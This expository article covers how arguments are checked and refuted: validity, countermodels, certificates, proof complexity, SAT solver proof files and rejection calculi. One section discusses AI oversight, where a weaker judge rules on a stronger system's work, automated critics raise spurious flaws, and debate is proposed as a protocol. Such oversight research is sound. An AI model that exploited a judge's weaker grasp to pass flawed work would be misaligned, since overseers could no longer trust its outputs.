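# Verifying and refuting arguments: how a checker can confirm a proof or certify a flaw

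## What it means to check an argument or to show that it fails

To check an argument is to decide whether the reasons offered for a conclusion support it. The core of this task is well understood for proofs in logic and mathematics, where the writer sets out the proof line by line and a reader or computer program checks each line against the rules that justify it. How to show that an argument fails is less settled. A critic may point to a bad step, describe a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion does not, or simply report being unconvinced. These objections establish different things, and the last may establish nothing.

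An argument consists of premises, a conclusion, and any intermediate steps that the arguer offers to connect them. Here is a short one:

1. Some ducks are birds. (premise)
2. No birds are mammals. (premise)
3. So all ducks are birds. (from line 1)
4. So no ducks are mammals. (from lines 2 and 3)

The premises and the conclusion come from *Philosophy 112*, an online logic course, and line 3 is the step that a hasty reader would probably fill in. All four lines are true, so checking the truth of each one separately would not reveal the flaw. The flaw is the "so" in line 3, because the fact that some ducks are birds does not imply that all of them are.

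### Three questions about one argument

*Is the derivation correct?* A derivation is a written sequence of steps, each claimed to follow from earlier ones by a stated rule. Lines 1 to 4 form an incorrect derivation because no acceptable rule leads from "some" to "all", although line 4 does follow from lines 2 and 3.

Whether the conclusion follows from the premises depends only on lines 1, 2 and 4. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. This one is invalid. In the counterexample from *Philosophy 112*, some ducks are birds and some are mammals, so both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

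*Is the conclusion true?* Yes, and zoology settles that, whatever anyone thinks of the argument.

Logicians call an argument sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The duck argument has true premises but is not valid, so it is not sound. Changing line 1 to "All ducks are birds" makes it both valid and sound. An argument can also be valid without being sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a valid argument with false premises and an absurd conclusion: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices.

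In the duck example, the derivation is bad and the conclusion also fails to follow, but a derivation can be bad even when its conclusion does follow. Suppose a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below. The answer is right, and it follows from the rules of arithmetic (divide top and bottom by 16). The pupil's step is still invalid, since the same move turns 16/61 into 1. A grader would be right to mark the step wrong, but wrong to deny that 16/64 equals 1/4.

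If the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, a correct derivation shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, and if the premises are also true, so is the conclusion. When true premises have led to a false conclusion, the argument is invalid and there must be a bad step somewhere, even if nobody has found it. But a conclusion may still follow from the premises when the derivation contains a bad step, and it may still be true when the argument is invalid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns that finding a flaw in one argument for a conclusion is no ground for rejecting the conclusion.

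### What a critic can hand to a checker

A checker is a person or program that accepts or rejects either an argument or a claim that the argument is flawed. Ideally, the checker receives a certificate, which is an object that it can inspect with modest effort and that settles the question.

This use of "certify" comes from computer science. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that deliver, with each answer, a certificate that the answer is right. Its tutorial example is a program that decides whether the points in a network of points and lines can be coloured red or blue so that each line joins a red point to a blue one. If they can, the program outputs the colouring. If they can't, it outputs a closed loop with an odd number of points. Alternating colours around such a loop always leaves two neighbours with the same colour,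 so the network can't be coloured either. In both cases the user can confirm the answer without trusting the program or knowing how it works.

The same paper describes how the developers of LEDA, a software library, came to adopt the idea. In 1993 a researcher sent two of them, Mehlhorn and Näher, a network that their program had declared impossible to draw without crossing lines, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The drawing was a certificate that refuted the program's answer. The program had given no evidence for its answer that they could check, and Mehlhorn and Näher needed some days to find the bug. The library later gained a routine that supports every "no" answer by identifying a part of the network that cannot be drawn without crossing lines. Users still have to trust the checker. Alkassar and colleagues mention that an earlier published checker for another problem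 omitted one of the tests it needed, and they went on to formally verify a checker of that kind.

For the duck argument, the certificate of invalidity is a countermodel: an interpretation or situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives two ways to produce a counterexample. One is to describe a circumstance, as *Philosophy 112* does with its mammalian ducks. The other is to keep the form of the argument and change its subject:

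- Some pets are birds.
- No birds are mammals.
- So no pets are mammals.

Both premises are true, and anyone familiar with dogs can see that the conclusion is false. A checker only has to confirm these three points to show that the argument fails.

If line 1 had read "All ducks are birds", no countermodel would exist, and a critic would have to ask for a correct derivation instead. The philosopher Greg Restall, in *key ideas in the theory of proofs* (2006), calls this a duality, in which proofs show validity and counterexamples show invalidity. Each bears on the opposite verdict only by its absence, which a critic cannot present as evidence.

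A flaw witness is an explicit item showing that a step fails, such as a false statement, a contradiction or a misapplied theorem. It establishes less than a countermodel does. Against line 3 of the duck argument, it is enough to observe that some pets are birds but not all are. This shows that line 3 doesn't follow from line 1, but leaves open whether the conclusion follows from the premises in some other way. It doesn't, but showing that requires the countermodel. Likewise, the fraction 16/61 is a flaw witness against the pupil's cancelling, even though 16/64 does equal 1/4.

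A gap is less serious than an error. If the arguer had written line 3 without the "so", as a bare assertion, the line would lack support, but nobody would have drawn a bad inference. A gap can sometimes be repaired, and a field guide to birds would repair this one by supplying another premise. Both kinds of flaw appeared when experts reviewed 137 proofs from user studies for *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose with the help of the proof-checking program Lean. They found 56 proofs fully correct. Of the other 81, 57 had at least one wrong step, and 24 were incomplete although every step in them was correct.

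The experts also counted 1,038 correct steps and 117 wrong ones. A failed proof often has only one or a few bad steps, so a useful critic has to identify where it fails. *FaithSieve* (2026), a method for evaluating mathematical proofs, looks for the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable. In the duck argument that step is line 3, so a critic who objected to line 4 would have picked the wrong line.

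### Why a checker needs three verdicts

A checker needs a verdict of inconclusive, in addition to verified and refuted, for steps that it can neither confirm nor show to be wrong.

A long, fruitless search for a proof does not refute a sentence. As the Open Logic Project's *Proof-theoretic concepts*, a chapter of a logic textbook, explains, someone may fail to prove a sentence in a thousand different ways because the proof is too long and complex to find, or because the search was lazy. Establishing that a sentence is unprovable requires showing that no proof is possible, which is a claim about all proofs and not only the attempted ones. Similarly, the Open Logic Project's *Reasoning about interpretations* points out that a sentence that is true in a thousand interpretations may still be false in another, because there are infinitely many more. A checker who has looked hard for a derivation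 and for a countermodel, and has found neither, does not yet know which of them exists. A mechanical search is guaranteed to find one or the other eventually only in some simple formal languages.

People who build automated theorem provers have written the distinction into the reports that their programs issue. Sutcliffe (2008), in *The SZS Ontologies for Automated Reasoning Software*, sets out a standard list of verdicts:

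- "Theorem" means that the conjecture follows from the axioms, and a proof can accompany it.
- "CounterSatisfiable" means that it does not follow. A model in which the axioms are true and the conjecture false can accompany this verdict.
- "CounterTheorem" is stronger: the axioms prove the conjecture false.
- "Timeout", "GaveUp" and "Unknown" belong to a separate family, for programs that have not established anything.

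The correct report on the duck argument is CounterSatisfiable. CounterTheorem would be wrong, because the premises fail to support the conclusion but do not contradict it. In the last family, Sutcliffe distinguishes no success from failure, since the program may still be running or may not have started. The current version of the list, TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, also recommends reporting "ContradictoryAxioms" where it applies. Any conclusion follows from premises that cannot all be true together, so an argument built on them is valid but gives no reason to accept its conclusion.

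*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) applies the three verdicts to single steps of proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. An AI agent labels each step open, verified or flawed. It may label a step flawed only if it can produce an explicit flaw witness, and a difficult step that it fails to close stays open. Every alleged flaw is examined again, and if it is only a quibble over an unstated convention, the step goes back to open. The proof as a whole, however, can only be accepted or rejected, and the agent rejects it after five rounds without progress. This policy is defensible if the priority is to avoid accepting a bad proof, but "rejected" then covers both proofs with a demonstrated error and proofs that the agent could not follow.

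Designers of proof-checking systems differ on whether an alleged error should stand when there is doubt about it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a procedure that rewrites a proof in a more explicit form, looks for errors, and then has a reviewing model sort the alleged errors into genuine ones and false alarms. An alleged error stands by default. The reviewer can dismiss it only by quoting a passage of the original proof that supplies what was allegedly missing or misstated. The instructions forbid dismissing it because the critic's mathematics is wrong, so a bad objection could survive this stage.

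### When the judge is weaker than the system

This matters for AI oversight, where a judge may have to rule on the work of a system more capable than the judge. Such a judge cannot redo the work and will probably rely on a critic, perhaps another AI system, to point out flaws. The judge must then decide whether each alleged flaw is real, and some are not. *LeanSide* marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error, even though it used a formal proof checker. One of Sun's cases is harder to judge. The agent objected to a proof that inverts the diagonal entries of a matrix, because the stated condition on the matrix allows some of those entries to be zero. Experts in the area assume the entries are positive, and had passed the proof. A judge who doesn't know this convention will find the objection convincing.

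Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) noted in *AI safety via debate* that a flaw in an argument may itself be too hard to judge, and that "flaws could have their own flaws". They proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in short turns and a weaker human judge decides who wins. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

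A judge needs more than a critic's confidence to conclude that an argument is flawed. When can a critic certify a flaw, rather than just claim there is one, and what would the certificate be?

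## Formal logic: proofs, countermodels and which side is easier to certify

Formal logic can determine exactly whether validity or invalidity is easier to certify, because it fixes in advance what counts as a sentence, a step and an interpretation. The answer depends on the logic. In propositional logic, the simplest, a countermodel is always short, but a proof may be enormous. In first-order logic, which is richer, every valid argument has a proof, but any given method of certifying invalidity will fail for some invalid arguments.

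### What a rejected line proves

Here is a short derivation, written out in full:

1. If the alarm is set, the door is locked. (premise)
2. If the door is locked, the house is empty. (premise)
3. The alarm is set. (premise)
4. The door is locked. (from lines 1 and 3, by modus ponens)
5. The house is empty. (from lines 2 and 4, by modus ponens)

Modus ponens is the rule that Y follows from "if X then Y" and X. To check line 4, a program confirms that line 1 has the form "if X then Y", that line 3 matches X symbol for symbol, and that line 4 matches Y. The check doesn't depend on what "alarm" means. The program checks line 5 the same way, and it accepts lines 1 to 3 because the arguer labelled them as premises.

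Cook and Reckhow analyse derivations of this kind in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (1979). Proof assistants such as Lean apply the same kind of check to a much richer language. An accepted derivation shows that the conclusion follows as long as the rules are sound, meaning they never lead from truths to a falsehood.

Suppose a writer leaves out line 4 and claims to get "The house is empty" from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens. The checker rejects this step, because line 3 would have to be "The door is locked" and it isn't. But the conclusion does follow, as the full derivation shows.

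Compare a second faulty derivation:

1. If the alarm is set, the door is locked. (premise)
2. The door is locked. (premise)
3. The alarm is set. (from lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

The checker again rejects line 3 because line 2 doesn't match the "if" part of line 1. This time the derivation can't be repaired, because a house with a locked door and no alarm set is a countermodel. The two rejections look alike because in each case the checker compared one line with one rule, without searching for other derivations.

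The systems that Cook and Reckhow study are also complete, meaning that any conclusion that follows from some premises can be derived from them. In such a system, an argument is invalid exactly when every attempted derivation contains a bad line. Rejecting one attempt leaves infinitely many others, but a countermodel rules them all out, because sound rules cannot lead from premises that are true in it to a conclusion that is false in it.

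### Propositional logic: short countermodels and long proofs

Both alarm arguments belong to propositional logic, which represents whole sentences such as "the door is locked" by letters and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". An interpretation assigns true or false to each letter. The countermodel to the second argument makes "the alarm is set" false and "the door is locked" true. For an argument with 300 letters, a countermodel is a list of 300 values. A checker substitutes these values for the letters and works out whether the premises are true and the conclusion false.

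Proving an argument valid means showing that no assignment of truth values makes its premises true and its conclusion false. An argument with n sentence letters has 2ⁿ assignments, which for 300 letters is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A derivation can be far shorter than a table of all the assignments, but nobody knows how much shorter it can be for the hardest arguments.

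Computer scientists express the difference with three classes of yes-or-no problems:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of polynomial length that a checker can confirm in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such certificates.

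Deciding whether a propositional argument is invalid is in NP, because a falsifying assignment certifies a "yes" answer. The same assignment certifies a "no" when the question is whether the argument is valid, so that problem is in coNP. Both classes are defined by how hard a certificate is to check, and finding one may be much harder.

Confirming that a solution exists can take far less work than proving that no better one does. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a record-setting round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could add up the distances and confirm that a trip of that length exists. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of computation on one processor, to prove that no shorter trip exists.

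Cook and Reckhow made precise the question of whether some way of writing proofs makes validity as easy to certify as invalidity. They work with tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. An argument is valid exactly when "if the premises, then the conclusion" is a tautology. They define a proof system broadly, as any format in which a program can check proofs in polynomial time and in which all tautologies, and only tautologies, have proofs. Even a full truth table qualifies as a proof. The question is whether some proof system is polynomially bounded, meaning that every tautology has a proof no longer than a fixed power of the tautology's length.

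Cook and Reckhow show that a proof system with short proofs of all tautologies exists if and only if NP equals coNP. If such a system existed, its proofs would be short certificates of validity, so the validity problem would be in NP. Every other problem in coNP would then be in NP too, because each can be translated efficiently into the question of whether a formula is a tautology. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then every tautology has a short certificate, and the format of those certificates counts as a proof system.

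Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system is polynomially bounded. Nobody has proved this for every possible proof system. Such a proof would separate NP from coNP and also P from NP, because an algorithm that decides a problem also decides the opposite problem if its "yes" and "no" answers are swapped. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. He explains that proving P differs from NP is hard because the proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of.

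In 1979 the best general upper limit that Cook and Reckhow knew for the length of the shortest proof was exponential. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard form of the problem of deciding whether any assignment makes a formula true. The algorithm runs in subexponential but not polynomial time, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, and Lean has checked a slightly weaker version of the time limit. When no assignment satisfies a formula, a log of the algorithm's run can serve as a proof of that, so the general limit on proof length is now subexponential too. The result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many researchers had relied. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the result lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to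 95%. He went back up to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

Much more is known about particular proof systems, such as resolution. Resolution has one rule, which applies to clauses (lists of alternatives joined by "or"). From "x or C" and "not x or D", the rule derives "C or D", since x can't be both true and false. A resolution proof that an argument is valid starts from the premises and the negation of the conclusion and derives the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be true.

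Resolution does not always provide short certificates that a formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment makes it true. Worrell's lecture notes on logic use the example of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if n pigeons sit in n − 1 boxes, some box contains at least two. For three pigeons and two boxes, the denial of this principle takes nine clauses. Three put each pigeon in one box or the other, and six prevent any two pigeons from sharing a box. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in n bounds the length of even the shortest resolution proofs for these formulas. The lecture notes *More Pigeons, and a Proof Complexity Lower Bound* state the lower bound as 2 to the power of some positive constant times n.

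The pigeonhole principle is obvious, and a system slightly stronger than resolution can prove it briefly. Suppose that ten pigeons sit in nine boxes without sharing. Remove pigeon 10 and box 9, and if another pigeon was in box 9, move it to the box that pigeon 10 left. Nine pigeons now sit in eight boxes without sharing. Repeating this step eventually puts two pigeons in one box without sharing, a contradiction. Extended resolution can express this argument because it allows new letters as abbreviations, such as one for "after the move, pigeon 3 is in box 5". Haken notes that extended resolution has polynomial-length proofs of the same formulas. His theorem therefore applies to resolution and leaves open whether some other system has short proofs of every tautology.

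### The proof files of SAT solvers

People usually use a SAT solver to test large propositional formulas. This is a program that looks for an assignment of truth values that makes every clause in a list true. To test an argument, a user enters the premises and the negation of the conclusion. Any assignment the solver finds is a countermodel. If it reports "unsatisfiable", the argument is valid, provided the solver is right. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that anyone can check an assignment, but a bare "unsatisfiable" gives them nothing to check.

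Modern solvers therefore write a proof file. Philipp gives a very small example in a format called LRAT, which starts from four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

One can read the first three as premises and the fourth as the negation of the conclusion "x and y". The proof file adds two lines:

5. x (hint: 1, 2)
6. the empty clause (hint: 5, 3, 4)

To check line 5, the checker supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. For line 6, the checker follows the hint again. Line 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 is therefore false. No assignment satisfies all four clauses, so the argument is valid. The checker never has to search, because the hints list which clauses to use and in what order.

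*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) traces the development of formats for UNSAT proofs. The first certificates were complete resolution proofs, which were difficult for solvers to write. RUP let the solver record only the clauses it had derived, so the checker had to reconstruct the reasons for them. DRAT later let the solver also mark clauses it no longer needed. LRAT restored enough of the reasons, as hints, that checking a file can take less time than solving the problem.

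The files can still be very large. *Toward a Formally Verified Optimality Certificate for OGR(29)* (2026) is a plan for certifying the shortest ruler with 29 marks on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. If a solver finds a ruler with this property, a program can check all 406 distances in microseconds. The plan proposes a formula with about 671,000 variables and 115 million clauses to rule out such a ruler of length 756. Solvers would divide the search into parts, and a program would join their proof files into one certificate.

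A user also has to know which formula the file refutes. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), a search for certain grids of numbers, the researchers add clauses during the run to make the search exhaustive. The proof file records these clauses as trusted, so the checker verifies only the solver's deductions, and a reader has to look elsewhere for the reasons behind the added clauses. Philipp found that one solver, for a richer class of formulas, produced valid proofs that refuted a different problem from the one the user had entered. He also found four solvers that wrongly reported "unsatisfiable", and three proof checkers, including the widely used drat-trim, with errors that could make them accept a false claim.

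Philipp's own system accepts an answer only if a formally verified checker approves the certificate. The verdict "not certified" proves nothing about the formula, which may still be unsatisfiable, or about the certificate, since the checker may have rejected a correct one.

### First-order logic: every valid argument has a proof

Propositional logic cannot express the duck argument, because it treats "some ducks are birds" as a single unit with no internal structure. First-order logic adds "every", "some", and words for properties and relations. An interpretation now consists of a domain (the things under discussion) and a choice of which of them have each property or stand in each relation. The domain may be infinite, and there are infinitely many interpretations, so a checker can't run through them all.

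Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid first-order argument has a derivation in a suitable system of rules. A program can therefore generate every finite string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a derivation of the conclusion from the premises. If the argument is valid, the program eventually finds one and stops, but otherwise it runs forever. Logicians call a problem semi-decidable when some procedure eventually confirms every "yes" but may never return a "no".

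In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide validity for every first-order argument. Turing's proof starts from the question of whether a computer program will ever stop.

1. No program correctly decides, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose that a program H did. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. It runs forever if H answers "stops", and it stops if H answers "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't. So H cannot exist.
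2. For any program M, one can mechanically write a first-order argument about it. The premises describe M's starting state and how each state leads to the next. The conclusion is that M reaches a stopping state.
3. If M stops, the argument is valid, because one can derive M's state after the first step, then after the second, and so on until it stops. If M never stops, the argument is invalid, because M's endless run is a countermodel: it makes the premises true and the conclusion false.
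4. A program that decided validity would therefore decide whether any program stops, and step 1 rules that out.
5. Now suppose that some sound procedure eventually confirmed every *invalid* argument. One could alternate between it and the search for proofs, running each for a moment at a time. Every argument is either valid or invalid, so one of the two would stop, and together they would decide validity. Step 4 rules that out too.

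The last step also implies that no trustworthy format for certificates of invalidity can cover every invalid argument. A format is trustworthy if no valid argument has a certificate and a program can check each certificate in finite time. If such a format covered every invalid argument, a program could generate all possible certificates, check them one by one, and eventually confirm that each invalid argument is invalid, which the last step rules out. The same limit applies to rejection systems, which derive invalidity by rules of their own. An argument that one format leaves out may still have a certificate in another, so the limit does not make any particular invalid argument impossible to refute.

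Valid arguments have the advantage that a proof always exists, but it need not be short. No general method can calculate, from the length of an argument, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a program could decide whether any argument is valid by searching for a proof up to that limit, and no program can do this for every argument.

### When only finite domains count

Consider this argument:

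- Everything is less than something.
- If one thing is less than a second, and the second is less than a third, then the first is less than the third.
- So something is less than itself.

By the second premise, less-than is transitive. Suppose a domain contains just three things, a, b and c, where a is less than b and b is less than c. By the first premise, c must be less than something too. If c is less than a, then transitivity makes a less than itself. If c is less than b, then b is less than itself for the same reason. If c is less than itself, the conclusion is already true.

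This works in any nonempty finite domain. From any starting element, we can build a sequence in which each element is less than the next. If the domain has n elements, some element must appear twice in the first n + 1 terms, by the pigeonhole principle. By transitivity, that element is less than itself. In an empty domain, both premises are trivially true and the conclusion is false, but standard first-order logic excludes empty domains.

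The natural numbers are a countermodel. Every number is less than the next one, less-than is transitive, and no number is less than itself. The argument is therefore invalid in first-order logic, although it has no finite countermodel. Because the domain is infinite, a checker can't go through the numbers one at a time, so it needs a description of the domain and a proof that the premises are true and the conclusion false there. These are easy to give here but may not be in other cases.

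Two people can disagree about an argument of this form without either making a logical mistake. Suppose someone argues that everything has a cause, that a cause of a thing's cause also causes that thing, and that something must therefore cause itself. The conclusion follows if there are only finitely many things, but not if the chain of causes can go back forever. An arguer who relies on finiteness should add it as a premise, but no set of first-order sentences is true in exactly the finite domains.

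If only finite domains count, the asymmetry reverses. Every invalid argument then has a finite countermodel, and a program can find it by going through all interpretations with one element, then all those with two, and so on. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure confirms exactly the arguments that are valid in every finite domain.

The reasoning again uses programs that may not stop. For any program M, one can write a description of a complete run, from the starting state to a stopping state, that is true in some finite domain exactly when M stops. A run that stops uses finitely many steps and finite memory, so a finite domain can represent it. An argument with this description as its premise and a contradiction as its conclusion is invalid over finite domains if M stops and valid if M never does. A procedure that confirmed every finitely valid argument would therefore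 confirm that M never stops whenever that is true. Running M confirms that it stops, if it does. Using both methods together would decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

The three cases compare as follows:

| | Certificate that an argument is valid | Certificate that an argument is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | A proof always exists. Nobody knows whether some system always has a short one. | A falsifying assignment always exists and is short. |
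| First-order logic, all non-empty domains | A proof always exists, with no computable limit on its length. | No sound, checkable format covers every case. |
| First-order logic, finite non-empty domains only | No sound, checkable format covers every case. | A finite countermodel always exists, with no computable limit on its size. |

### What a failed search for countermodels shows

Finite model finders are programs that search for countermodels with finite domains. They look for an interpretation in which the premises and the negated conclusion are all true, whereas a theorem prover tries to derive a contradiction from them. One of the best known is William McCune's Mace, short for "Models And Counter-Examples".

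One common method is to fix the size of the domain and turn the problem into propositional logic. The duck argument concludes "no ducks are mammals" from the premises "some ducks are birds" and "no birds are mammals". With one element in the domain, the finder needs three letters, for whether that element is a duck, a bird and a mammal. The first premise makes it a duck and a bird, and the second prevents it from being a mammal, so the conclusion is true and there is no countermodel of size one. With two elements, the finder can make the first only a duck and a bird, and the second only a duck and a mammal. Both premises are now true and the conclusion is false, so this model certifies that the argument is invalid, and a person can easily check it.

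The same method never succeeds on the less-than argument. For a domain of three elements, it uses nine letters, one for each ordered pair. The first premise becomes three clauses, one for each element. Transitivity becomes 27 clauses, and the negated conclusion, that no element is less than itself, adds three more. A SAT solver finds that no assignment satisfies all 33. The finder then tries four elements, then five, where the relation can be arranged in more than 33 million ways, and it fails at every finite size. A theorem prover never finds a derivation either, because none exists. If both programs run out of time, the right report is one of the "not established" verdicts on Sutcliffe's list. A person can settle the matter in a sentence by pointing to the natural numbers, which satisfy both premises even though no number is less than itself.

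If the program has covered every possibility up to some size, a failed search proves that there is no countermodel up to that size. Proof files from the SAT solver can certify such a result, for example that no countermodel has five or fewer elements. By itself, this is weak evidence of validity, because the smallest countermodel may have six elements, a billion, or infinitely many.

For some kinds of argument, logicians know how far a search has to go. If an argument uses only properties, such as being a duck or being a mammal, and no relations between things, then any countermodel can be reduced to one with at most 2ᵏ elements, where k is the number of properties. This is because when two elements have exactly the same properties, removing one still leaves a countermodel. The duck argument uses three properties, so the limit is eight elements. If its first premise had been "all ducks are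 birds", the finder would have found no countermodel at any size from one to eight, which would have proved the argument valid.

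## Showing that an argument fails without a countermodel

A critic who has no countermodel to an argument can sometimes refute it by using another argument already known to be invalid. If argument B is invalid, and the critic proves that B would be valid if argument A were, then A is invalid too. Goranko, Pulcini and Skura (2019) recount in *Refutation systems* that Aristotle gave counterexamples to some invalid syllogisms and rejected others because their validity would have made an already rejected syllogism valid.

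Mathematicians apply the same reasoning to long proofs. If a proof's conclusion contradicts a known result, or its method would also prove something false, the proof contains a mistake. The critic may be unable to find it, and for that reason authors have sometimes refused for years to concede that their proof was wrong.

### Rejecting formulas by rule

In 1951 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz complained that modern logic had studied how to accept a statement and neglected how to reject one. He had published a formal system for rejection in 1939. In the notation that Goranko and his co-authors use, ⊢ A marks the formula A as valid and ⊣ A marks it as non-valid. For classical propositional logic, Łukasiewicz's approach adds one axiom and two rules to an ordinary proof system:

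- The axiom is ⊣ p, where p is a single letter.
- Reverse modus ponens: from ⊢ A→B and ⊣ B, derive ⊣ A.
- Reverse substitution: if replacing letters in A by formulas turns A into B, then from ⊣ B derive ⊣ A.

*A Non-Binary Method for Finding Interpolants* (2026), which uses a more recent system of this kind, states that such a system can be trusted if its axioms are non-valid and its rules preserve non-validity. Łukasiewicz's axiom is a single letter, which is non-valid because it can be false. Reverse modus ponens preserves non-validity because, if A and A→B were both valid, B would be valid too. Reverse substitution preserves it because a valid formula stays valid under any substitution for its letters. This rule works only from the result of a substitution back to the original formula, since the system rejects p, but replacing p with p→p gives a valid formula.

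The faulty alarm argument from the previous section makes a good test. Its premises are "if the alarm is set, the door is locked" and "the door is locked", and its conclusion is "the alarm is set". With p for the alarm and q for the door, the argument is valid exactly when ((p→q) and q)→p is a tautology. To reject this formula, let T stand for the tautology p→p:

1. ⊣ p (axiom)
2. ⊢ (((p→T) and T)→p)→p (a tautology)
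3. ⊣ ((p→T) and T)→p (from lines 1 and 2, by reverse modus ponens)
4. ⊣ ((p→q) and q)→p (from line 3, by reverse substitution, with T in place of q)

Line 2 needs an ordinary proof, but a simple one. T is always true, so p→T is too. The "if" part of ((p→T) and T)→p is therefore true, so the whole formula can be true only when p is. A program can check the other three lines by matching symbols.

The derivation contains a countermodel. Replacing q with a tautology amounts to making q true, and rejecting p amounts to making p false, which gives the house with a locked door and no alarm set. The same method works for any invalid propositional formula. Given an assignment that makes the formula false, replacing each true letter with a tautology and each false letter with a contradiction produces a formula that is false under every assignment. This new formula implies p, so reverse modus ponens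 rejects it, and reverse substitution then rejects the original. The system is therefore complete, meaning that it can reject every invalid formula.

Rejecting a formula is weaker than denying it. As *A Meta-Logic of Inference Rules* (2014) points out, Łukasiewicz did not equate rejection with negation. A complete system rejects both p and "not p", since neither is valid. On Sutcliffe's list of verdicts, rejection corresponds to CounterSatisfiable and denial to CounterTheorem.

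Later systems keep the assignment in view from the start. In a calculus that Michael Tiomkin published in 1988, a line has formulas on both sides of the sign ⊣, and it means that some assignment makes everything on the left true and everything on the right false. Tiomkin gave rules for "not" and "or", and Piero Bonatti and Valentin Goranko independently supplied the remaining ones. The alarm argument now takes four short lines:

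1. q, q ⊣ p
2. p→q, q ⊣ p
3. (p→q) and q ⊣ p
4. ⊣ ((p→q) and q)→p

Line 1 is an axiom because it contains only single letters and none of them appears on both sides. Line 2 follows because p→q is true whenever q is true. Line 3 joins the two premises, and line 4 uses the fact that an implication is false when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Each rule takes one earlier line, so a derivation never branches, and the assignment that works for line 1 works for every later line. Bonatti and Achille Varzi called such systems complementary because they derive exactly the formulas that the ordinary system cannot prove. Pulcini and Skura write in *What is refutation?* that systems with reverse substitution serve theoretical purposes, while those without it are useful for building countermodels and deciding whether a formula is valid.

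### Where complete rejection systems exist

Completeness is harder to get outside classical propositional logic. Łukasiewicz found that Aristotle's rejections did not cover every invalid syllogism, so he added two more to the starting list. The longer list covered all the invalid syllogisms, but not every non-valid expression built from their sentences. His student Jerzy Słupecki proved that no finite list of rejected axioms would be enough, and completed the system with a new rule.

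Łukasiewicz conjectured in 1952 that one further rule would suffice for intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. The rule derives ⊣ (A or B) from ⊣ A and ⊣ B. It is wrong in classical logic, where it would reject "p or not p". In 1957 Georg Kreisel and Hilary Putnam disproved the conjecture by finding a stronger logic in which the rule is also safe. The proposed system could never reject a formula that is valid in this stronger logic, even though some of those formulas are not valid intuitionistically. Dana Scott built a complete system in the same year, with an infinite family of rules. Logicians have since found complete systems for many modal logics, which deal with necessity and possibility.

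First-order logic cannot have a complete rejection system, because no program can decide first-order validity. The best available substitute rejects exactly the formulas that have finite countermodels. Theodore Hailperin gave such a system for a restricted first-order language in 1961, and Goranko and Skura extended the result to all first-order languages in 2018. Their system can reject the duck argument but not the less-than argument from the previous section, which has no finite countermodel. A logician could add the less-than argument as a further rejected axiom and then reject every argument whose validity would imply that the less-than argument is valid, but there would always be invalid arguments the system couldn't reject.

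### Counterexamples to a lemma and to a theorem

A published mathematical proof is rarely a full derivation, and an objection to it may concern the theorem or only a step in the proof. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a counterexample global if it refutes the theorem and local if it refutes a lemma, an intermediate claim in the proof. The theorem may still be true when a local counterexample refutes one of its lemmas.

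Lakatos's main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A proof that goes back to Cauchy runs as follows:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. The total V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
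3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner, so again the total doesn't change.
4. One triangle remains, with 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face. Its total is 1, as required.

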